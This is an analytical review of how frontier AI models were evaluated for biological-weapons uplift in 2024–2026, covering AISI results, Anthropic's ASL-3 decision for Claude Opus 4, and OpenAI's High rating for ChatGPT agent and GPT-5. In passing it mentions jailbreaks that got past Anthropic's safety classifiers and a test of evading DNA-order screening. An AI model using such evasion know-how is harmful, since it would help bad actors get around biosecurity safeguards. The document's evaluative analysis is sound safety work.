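In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. In August, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks.

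### The gap between answers and laboratory skill

The main objection to all these tests is that answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a report on a later laboratory trial, compares this to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving a car. Some tacit knowledge is physical, such as how to handle fragile cells without killing them. No written test, multiple-choice or otherwise, can measure whether a model helps a novice learn it.

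Ho and Berg accepted this objection but thought that sceptics might overstate it. Some tacit knowledge is not physical. For example, an experienced virologist may recognise from a description why a culture has failed, and can explain the reason. VCT tests this kind of knowledge, and the models' scores should worry anyone who had assumed that only trained people could supply it. Ho and Berg also noted that virologists do not generally consider physical skill a much greater obstacle than others, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory.

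Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and identify elements of his success that a language model could put into words. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult technical work. But chemistry differs from work with living viruses, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

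Cai said that SecureBio had validated some AI-generated protocols in a wet lab, which is some evidence that models' written instructions can work in practice and are not merely plausible text. A novice would still have to be able to follow a sound protocol to benefit from it.

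## What the government institutes measured between 2023 and 2025

Developers choose which biology tests to run on their own models and often change the tests, so it is hard to compare companies or follow progress from one model to the next. A government institute can give the same tests to models from many developers. The UK founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its US counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

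By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models. It keeps its biology and chemistry questions private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. AISI also argues that a state body is better placed to bring national security information into its tests. But outsiders can't check the questions or the marking. AISI doesn't reveal which model got which score. It had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies before it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

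### The first public results

AISI released its first results in May 2024. It had asked five models and a group of human experts more than 600 biology and chemistry questions. The experts could search the web and take up to an hour. Three of the models did about as well as the experts and one did slightly worse, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. The fifth gave many incomplete or partly wrong answers. One model did better than the experts on some topics.

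Later that year, the UK and US institutes jointly ran pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings on either model, so the public ones came only from the US institute.

The US institute used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, the public benchmark. These were ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, and sets on DNA and protein sequences (SeqQA), scientific figures (FigQA) and tables (TableQA). The human experts had used software for the cloning and sequence questions, so the institute gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages. This made its comparison of models with experts fairer than OpenAI's.

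US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about the same on tables, and slightly higher on sequences. In their 2024 report on o1, that model matched the experts only on tables and scored lower on the other four sets. When the testers asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most frequent answer, it also matched the experts on cloning. But the cloning set has only 33 questions, so a score of around 60% has a standard error of eight or nine points.

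The ProtocolQA result is surprising because o1-preview scored two points above the experts in OpenAI's own test. But that test had only 108 questions, so a lead that small could easily be due to chance. The US institute also raised the experts' score by crediting them with the value of a random guess on every question they skipped, and it tested an early version of o1 that struggled to format its output. Whether a model had reached "expert level" in late 2024 therefore depended partly on how the testers scored the humans.

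The US institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options. Scores generally fell, as they had when OpenAI did the same with ProtocolQA. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one unit, so some of the drop came from strict marking.

These tests did not establish how dangerous the models were. The US institute had tested ordinary research tasks, not knowledge of weapons, and without data from laboratory trials, the implications of o1's scores for real-world risk remained uncertain. The UK's unpublished results were probably less reassuring, because AISI's later figures indicate that models released before o1 had already outscored human experts on its private questions in both biology and chemistry.

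### How AISI scores a model

Those figures appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI did not exist in 2022, so it tested the oldest models after their release and plotted them by release date. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version instead of the original, which may make early progress look slower than it was.

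The largest tests are two sets of more than 280 questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Models must write their answers, usually in 100 to 400 words, so they can't pick the right one by elimination. AISI has a second AI model mark the answers, using guidance the question writers prepared in advance on what counts as correct, partially correct or incorrect (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, 2024, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*).

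AI marking saves a lot of expert time, but the results depend on the AI marker's accuracy. When AISI tests a much more capable model or one from an unfamiliar family, human experts typically mark 50 of its answers on each question set as a check. The AI marker's agreement with them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is usually between 0.75 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good enough to detect large differences between models and people, but not to rank two models a few points apart. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no sign that AI markers favoured their own answers.

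The human scores may be a weaker part of the comparison. AISI's experts had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background could know a lot about biological threats but very little about why a cell culture died. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also found that when they paid a bonus for correct answers, some people gave up on hard questions and entered a short wrong answer to reach the next one. To try to prevent this, the two researchers worked with people they knew and looked for flaws in the payment scheme. Any remaining lack of effort would lower the experts' score and make the models look better by comparison. AISI does not report how many experts took each test.

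The models' scores may also be too low, because AISI often cannot retrain a model, does not give it the maximum computing time, and does not always build special tools for it. An attacker with an open-weight model could do all three.

### Answering questions and solving laboratory problems

AISI reports most scores as differences from the experts' average, expressed as a fraction of that average. In biology, the experts averaged 38%. Models released in 2022 were 0.4 below this baseline, so they scored about 23%. By 2025 the best models were 0.6 above it, so they scored about 61%, or about 23 percentage points more than the experts.

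| Test | Experts' score | Models first passed experts | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | 1.6 times the experts' score |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 | Above the experts, by less than in biology |
| Troubleshooting | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 | Almost 1.9 times the experts' score |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Second quarter of 2025, on two tasks | Above the experts on at least two tasks |

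This way of reporting may make chemistry look harder for the models than it is. A model that scored 61% in both subjects would be 0.6 above the experts in biology but less than 0.3 above them in chemistry, because the chemists did better than the biologists. AISI says that chemistry is quickly catching up, but some of the remaining gap could come from the choice of baseline.

The troubleshooting questions come from the same two question sets and describe common ways experiments go wrong. AISI first saw a model beat the experts on them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model it tested did so. AISI reports the best result relative to the biologists' 44%, which would put the best models at about 83%. That leaves little room for higher scores, so this test may soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

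That date fits GPT-4o's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, but not deep research's poor result on the written version of ProtocolQA in early 2025. AISI gives partial credit and tries several ways of prompting each model, which may explain some of the disagreement. The questions and the experts also differed. A model can evidently be better than experts at one set of laboratory problems and worse at another, so giving a single date for when models overtook experts at troubleshooting is too simple.

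AISI also tested whether models could help from a photograph, which matters because a beginner may lack the words to describe a problem. The questions imitate how a novice would ask about contamination, bacterial colonies in a dish or a reading on an instrument. For a long time the models' answers were far worse than those of a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts on two of the three tasks. Two of the tasks are in bacteriology and one is in virology, but AISI does not say on which two the model beat the experts.

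A novice who can send a picture has less need to work out which details to report. This weakens one objection to the Virology Capabilities Test. But the novice must still photograph the right thing, and many failures in biology aren't visible.

### Writing protocols and designing DNA

*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, 2024) noted that most evaluations at the time consisted of short questions. AISI therefore also asked models to write complete protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. It reports results for three procedures, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, but does not name them.

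Two AI models score each protocol's feasibility on a ten-point scale. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing, so the procedure could not work. AISI first saw models produce feasible protocols in late 2024. A model can write a protocol in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours, and the model can adjust it to the reader's level of knowledge.

AISI then had selected protocols tested in a wet lab to check that the scores were valid. This is important evidence, but AISI does not report how many protocols it checked, how it selected them or how many failed. A proper check of the scale would include some low-scoring protocols to see whether they fail as predicted. The results also depend on who did the work, because an experienced scientist may fill in a vague instruction without noticing, while a novice would get stuck.

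Models were less successful at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The designer has to find the right DNA sequences, assemble them in the right order and save the result in the correct format. AISI tested the first step separately in two easier exercises. The best models succeeded every time when told exactly which database entries to fetch. They did less well when given only a general description of what they needed, although their success rate was still rising in 2025.

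Models still could not reliably complete the whole design and, for example, joined sequences in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless estimates that AI help might cut the work from weeks to days. These findings are consistent only if someone with enough training to spot a misplaced sequence supervises the model, so in 2025 the help was more useful to a person with some background in molecular biology than to a complete beginner.

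### The trial of protocol writing

The clearest evidence of uplift in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes from a trial in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

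AISI did not publish the control group's success rate. The table shows what its result would mean for four possible rates.

| Feasible with the internet only | Feasible with a model | Range from the confidence interval | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 76% | 65–84% | 1.9 |

One in five people with a model succeed in the first row, and three in four in the last. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", but this is close to correct only if almost nobody in the control group succeeded. If 40% of the control group succeeded, a model made success less than twice as likely.

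Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the trials of early 2024 produced, because AISI's whole interval is far above 1, the value for no effect. If this is a 95% interval from an ordinary comparison of two groups, its width implies that AISI marked at least about 260 protocols, which would make the trial much larger than RAND's or OpenAI's.

Better models are one likely reason for the different result. AISI does not date the trial or name the models, but it found that models alone did not produce feasible protocols until late 2024, well after the earlier trials ended. The task may also matter, because RAND's teams had to plan an entire attack, while a chatbot can produce a single protocol in one reply.

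A participant could have asked the model for a protocol and handed in the answer, in which case the trial mostly measured the model's writing and the participant's ability to ask for it. An attacker could do the same, so the uplift in writing protocols is real. But the participants may not have understood what they submitted, and someone who doesn't understand a protocol will have trouble when a step fails. AISI describes only a laboratory check of selected protocols that models had written. Transformer's article says that AISI tested the capability in a wet lab, which could give the impression that the novices carried out their own protocols.

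### The unpublished laboratory studies

AISI has also run studies in which novices did the practical work. In a two-sentence summary, it reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

The first finding does not establish uplift, because some novices might also have succeeded with the internet alone. AISI defines an uplift study as one with an internet-only control group, so it may well have made the comparison, but it did not publish a success rate for either group. It also does not report the tasks, the number of participants or the models. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, goes further and claims that AI is helping non-experts do laboratory work "that would previously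 have been out of reach". The published evidence is not enough to confirm this, because it does not show what the novices would have achieved without a model.

The link between heavier use and success may mean that the models' advice helped, but there are other explanations. More motivated participants probably ask more questions and also take more care with their experiments. People who fail at an early step also have less time to ask about later ones. Randomly assigning participants more or less access would separate these explanations, which isn't possible when participants choose how much to use a model.

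AISI says it withheld details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and hopes to publish more of its research on laboratory work. Withholding the procedures and the models' answers makes sense, but it is harder to justify withholding the size of each group and the share that succeeded. AISI could publish those figures without naming the task, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

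## May 2025: Anthropic can no longer rule out its biological threshold

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The company had reserved these safeguards for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training obtain CBRN weapons. It said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this capability threshold, but did not claim that it had. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the older ASL-2 safeguards. Most of the published evidence for both decisions is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on the two models.

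Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported that the company's chief scientist thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create bioweapons.

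### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last model below the threshold

Three months earlier, Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be clearly below the threshold. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants averaged 24% with only the internet and 50% with a version of the model that had no safeguards. Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. Overall, people with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as those without it.

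Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. It later added that an uplift of five times or more in a "real-world" trial would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The measured uplift was 2.1 times, within the acceptable range. One employee scored 91%, but nobody in either trial produced a convincing plan without a critical failure.

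3.7 Sonnet was already hard to clear on other tests. It scored 69.7% on a long virology task. A score below 50% would have ruled out ASL-3 capabilities, and one above 80% would have counted as evidence for them. The model also did well enough on LAB-Bench that Anthropic stopped using that test to rule out danger. Anthropic cleared 3.7 Sonnet mainly because the model still made critical errors when it attempted a whole task, and warned of a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3.

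After that release, Anthropic decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were needed and to start finding their faults. Anthropic could not clear Opus 4 because of its test results, but those results were not the only reason the model got ASL-3 safeguards.

### The planning trial

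Anthropic repeated the planning trial for the new models, this time with groups of 8 to 10 outside participants who had up to two days. The design was otherwise much the same, with Deloitte marking the plans. Participants with a model could also use its tools for extended reasoning and online research.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
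| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier trial, updated rubric) | – | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Opus 4's users scored 38 percentage points above the control group, compared with gains of 26 and 30 points in the two trials of 3.7 Sonnet. But every participant made critical mistakes. Sonnet 4's score may be lower than the released model would have achieved, because its group used an earlier version that was probably less capable.

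The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable and about half the level it associated with significant additional risk. The company still said the result was "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3.

That was a reasonable judgment for such a small trial. Anthropic doesn't say what its ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual scores, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.8, well past the limit of 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.1 to 2.6, entirely below the limit. If the ± figures are margins of error for the averages, both intervals are wider and the case for clearing Sonnet 4 on this trial is weaker.

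The ratio also depends on the marking rubric. Deloitte changed the rubric between the two rounds, which lowered 3.7 Sonnet's ratio from about 2.1 to 1.53, but Anthropic kept the limit at 2.8. If Opus 4's ratio had been higher under the old rubric by the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, above the limit. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but the ratio changes too much with the rubric for the limit to settle a close case.

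### The other tests for ASL-3

Anthropic also compared the models on several tests without human participants. The figures in the table come from the Opus 4 system card, except for 3.7 Sonnet's virology score, which comes from that model's own report.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 69.7% on one task | 55% | 83% |
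| Long virology task 2 | Same | – | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four question sets | Human level on all four | Behind Sonnet 4 on three | Near human level on three | Human level or better on three |

The long virology tasks produced the most worrying results. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop them to test whether a model could plan and design a complicated process from beginning to end. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the score Anthropic had set for ruling in ASL-3 capabilities, but the company concluded only that the results increased its concern.

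There were good reasons not to treat the 83% score as proof. It was the best of five attempts, and most of the improvement came from computational design, with less from writing laboratory protocols. On another biology test, Anthropic rejected best-of-many scores because an attacker would not know which answer was correct. The same objection applies here, at least when an attacker cannot check the model's designs.

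The 69.7% for 3.7 Sonnet also cannot be compared directly with the newer scores. Anthropic says Sonnet 4 did slightly better than 3.7 Sonnet on both tasks, yet Sonnet 4's reported scores are lower than 69.7%. The scoring or the task must have changed between the two reports.

The weapons knowledge questions gave a more reassuring result. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33, no better than older models and far below the 27 that would have caused concern. But Anthropic considered the human marking unreliable. Its reported score for 3.7 Sonnet was 17 in February and 18 in May.

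The Virology Capabilities Test could not distinguish Opus 4 from the models Anthropic had cleared, because all of them had scored above the expert average. Sonnet 4 scored lower than 3.7 Sonnet. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 reached human level on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning but was well below it on scientific figures. SecureBio also designed a test of whether a model could get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and no model completed the whole task.

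For the expert red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days. The test had no numerical threshold, so Anthropic relied on their written assessment. The Deloitte staff saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but only minor improvement in Sonnet 4. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 seemed qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

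Opus 4 therefore stood out in the planning trial, the long virology tasks and the experts' assessments, but barely on the question tests. The first three are closer to what an attacker would need, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic published neither the tasks nor the experts' reports.

### Ruling out the next level

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4, which would apply to a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It found that Opus 4 was far below this level.

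One set of tests, developed with the company Faculty, covered six computational biology tasks related to analysing and designing pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the lower limit on four tasks. On another, half of the two new models' outputs scored above it. Some high scores came from answers the models already knew or could find in the literature, which made those tests less useful for measuring help with new research.

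SecureBio's "creative biology" questions tested the unusual knowledge someone would need to engineer harmless organisms in new ways. Opus 4 averaged 45% and 3.7 Sonnet 41%, a difference well within the uncertainty of each score. The test had no agreed passing score or completed human baseline, although SecureBio's researchers expected experts to get only about 10%. Anthropic treated the lack of improvement as weak evidence that Opus 4 was safe, but recognised that comparing each model only with the last one could miss a gradual rise to a dangerous level.

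Finally, one bioengineering and biosecurity expert questioned versions of Opus 4 over two days. The expert found some uplift in at least one area but thought the model was about as capable as 3.7 Sonnet. This evidence makes a large jump in help for experts unlikely. It is still weak evidence of how far below ASL-4 the model was, because Anthropic's best comparison was with a model that had never been tested in a controlled trial with experts. Anthropic ran trials with experts on its 2026 models.

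### The problem with a fivefold limit

Ho and Berg pointed out that the planning trial's upper limit, a fivefold improvement over the control group, may have been impossible to reach. The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, even perfect plans from everyone would be only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic had not said what the maximum score was, how it had chosen the limit, or what the rubric measured.

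The system card also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If this meant a difference of 80 percentage points, people with the model would have to score 105%, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggested another definition, the gain divided by the score with the model. On that definition, a fivefold ratio gives exactly 0.8, so the two limits would be the same. The 0.8 could also refer to the 80% average that Anthropic had set as its mark for 3.7 Sonnet. People could reach that score, which is 3.2 times the control group's, but those using Opus 4 did not.

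The 3.7 Sonnet report partly explains the mistake. Anthropic had derived the fivefold limit for a "real-world" trial, which might measure whether people succeed. If 2% succeeded without a model, a fivefold increase would mean only 10% succeeded with one. The company then applied the same limit to marks for written plans. It considered this cautious because a written trial leaves out obstacles such as acquiring tacit knowledge and materials, so it probably overstates how much a model helps in practice.

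But marks can also understate the gain. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and a group's average mark equals its chance of getting each step right. Scores of 25% and 63% would then mean about a 0.1% and a 10% chance of getting the whole plan right, roughly a hundredfold difference. Real plans are not this simple, and every plan in the trial contained critical errors. The example shows only that a limit on the probability of success can't be applied to marks without further calculation.

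The fivefold limit therefore couldn't show that a model was dangerous. The limit of 2.8 was attainable, since it required an average score of 70%, but Anthropic didn't explain where it came from either. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy about the rubric might prevent misuse, but that doesn't justify withholding the maximum score, which wouldn't help an attacker.

These criticisms were possible because Anthropic published more than its competitors. Ho and Berg found no limits for individual tests in the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but noted that nobody outside the companies could tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

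### The cost of wrongly ruling out danger

Anthropic's decision makes more sense as a response to uncertainty than as a finding about what Opus 4 could do. If Anthropic wrongly cleared the model, attackers might use it to start an epidemic before anyone noticed the mistake, whereas wrongly applying ASL-3 would add computing costs and block some legitimate questions. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

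The difference between these consequences is a strong argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Sonnet 4 also improved people's plans, and a mistake about that model could do as much harm. To treat the two models differently, Anthropic had to judge that the chance of serious harm from Sonnet 4 was low enough to accept. Anthropic says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test results, but it has not published the calculation or the resulting estimates.

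Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision. They did not think the tests strongly supported the claim that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but the tests made it plausible enough that Anthropic could not dismiss it. They also noted that developers have an incentive to test too little or under-report dangerous capabilities, because safeguards slow them down. Anthropic acted against that incentive by adding safeguards to a model whose main trial result was within the acceptable range.

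In 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which a dangerous capability would trigger stronger safeguards, and gave biology as one example. This approach was difficult to apply to Opus 4 because Anthropic could not tell whether the "if" condition was true. The company could act anyway because it was required to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

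### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 meant making Opus 4 harder to misuse and its parameters harder to steal. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitored users' requests and Opus 4's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to prevent sustained help with a dangerous process, especially through universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, and not to block every fact that someone could easily find elsewhere.

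The company also reviewed activity afterwards, paid researchers to report jailbreaks, and gave vetted organisations exemptions for legitimate work. When it repeated its biology-related test prompts with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. This was encouraging, but the test used simple requests with one reply each. Anthropic acknowledged that outside testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and said it had identified ways to fix them.

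Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's parameters. For example, two people had to approve access, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. A thief who obtained the parameters could run Opus 4 without the classifiers that guard against misuse.

### Anthropic's later explanation

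In September, Anthropic defended its concern more fully in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It argued that DNA synthesis had become cheaper and laboratory equipment easier to obtain, so missing knowledge might now be a larger share of what stops an attacker. It added that a model, unlike a website, could help with problems as they arise. Anthropic still described ASL-3 as a precaution and the danger as unlikely but severe, and said that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

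Anthropic presented its planning trial as an update to RAND's 2023 exercise, which had found no significant benefit from using a model. In Anthropic's trial, people using the Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Better models are probably part of the reason the results differ. But RAND's teams had seven weeks and used models that often refused, while Anthropic's participants had at most two days and used a model without safeguards. Quick help is more valuable on a shorter deadline, so the difference between the two results doesn't reflect better models alone.

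Anthropic also disclosed a small wet-lab trial from 2024, in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures with either Claude or only the internet. There was no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. The procedures were too simple to be good evidence for that, and they left little room for a model to help. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study of whether models could help non-experts with harder work, through the Frontier Model Forum and with the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio.

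## July 2025 onward: what OpenAI and the other developers decided

In June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that o3 was still below this threshold. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025). The company conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before choosing safeguards.

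OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, classifies a model as High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, which excludes complete beginners. Before releasing a High model, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

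### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run code. It was the first model the company treated as High. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reported no controlled trial of the agent with novices, so it based the decision on tests of the model and expert opinion.

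The largest gain came on World-Class Biology, a private SecureBio test of knowledge that few scientists have. SecureBio gave the agent ten of the questions, and it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, which was the agent's main strength. o3 scored 44% on the full test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so these ten questions were much harder for it than the rest. A different model with the same overall ability would probably beat o3 on questions chosen because o3 failed them. The result could also be partly luck, since a model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least four out of ten right about one time in twenty.

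SecureBio chose hard questions in the same way from the Virology Capabilities Test and found no gain. The agent answered the ten easier control questions and, like o3, failed the 15 hard ones. On small samples from two other private tests, covering human pathogens and molecular biology, it scored below o3. But the agent's behaviour seemed to have changed by then, with answers coming after about 15 seconds instead of long research, so those two scores are poor evidence of what it could do.

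OpenAI's own tests also showed little change. The agent did no better than earlier models on SecureBio's 350 virology questions. It got the highest score so far on the written version of ProtocolQA but scored below the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3 with web access, which would have put o3 level with the scientists, but lowered that figure after doing more to remove contamination.

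The experts who used the agent noticed more of a difference. Eight SecureBio staff found it about as good as o3 on many tasks but better at combining several sources, which they thought would be particularly useful to an attacker. Two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours found that its citations were more accurate than earlier models' and that it could handle background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

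The seven specialists OpenAI invited rated the agent's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected graduate students and researchers from other fields to benefit most. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

These opinions are the best evidence that the agent was more dangerous than o3, since a fixed set of questions can't measure how much it helps to have a system find and assemble the material. But the seven specialists expected the agent to most help people with more training than OpenAI's definition of a novice requires.

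### GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. OpenAI said this model remained "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice to that extent. It treated the model as High mainly to be ready for later updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio ran its question tests ten times on each model. It had developed the human pathogen and molecular biology tests the same way as the Virology Capabilities Test.

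| SecureBio test | Human experts | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | – | 44.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| World-Class Biology | – | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.4% |

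GPT-5 scored slightly higher than o3 on two tests and lower on three. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse, which scored only 37.7% on the full Virology Capabilities Test and 42.9% on the human pathogen test. Refusals were rare on these questions, so removing them could not help much, and the retraining may have made the model slightly worse at biology. On longer tasks and in manual questioning, SecureBio again found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3.

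OpenAI had meanwhile written a new test, TroubleshootingBench, to measure tacit knowledge without the risk that models had seen the answers. PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own labs, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. GPT-5 scored highest, but only one percentage point above o3.

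### Why the rating changed when the scores did not

These scores don't explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July if o3 was below High in June. o3 had already beaten 94% of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, and in its June warning OpenAI cited no result that separated o3 from a High model. But the company had spent months preparing safeguards and had put early versions of them on o3. Timing and caution seem to explain the rating better than a jump in ability, and OpenAI's stated reason for rating GPT-5 supports this reading.

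OpenAI anticipated part of the objection, saying that its earlier models were already close to High and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. This is a good reason not to judge a model only against the one before it, as Anthropic had also recognised. But OpenAI can't use this argument to show which model crossed the threshold unless it can say roughly where the threshold is. The same argument would also have been a reason to treat o3 as High, since o3 had improved on o1.

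Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision more forcefully in a post that Nolan quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025). He wrote that the claim that models provide only what a search could find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". He said he could not be sure the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The UK institute's trial of protocol writing, published that December, supports his claim about search engines. OpenAI's report on the agent included no such comparison of people using the model with people using only the internet.

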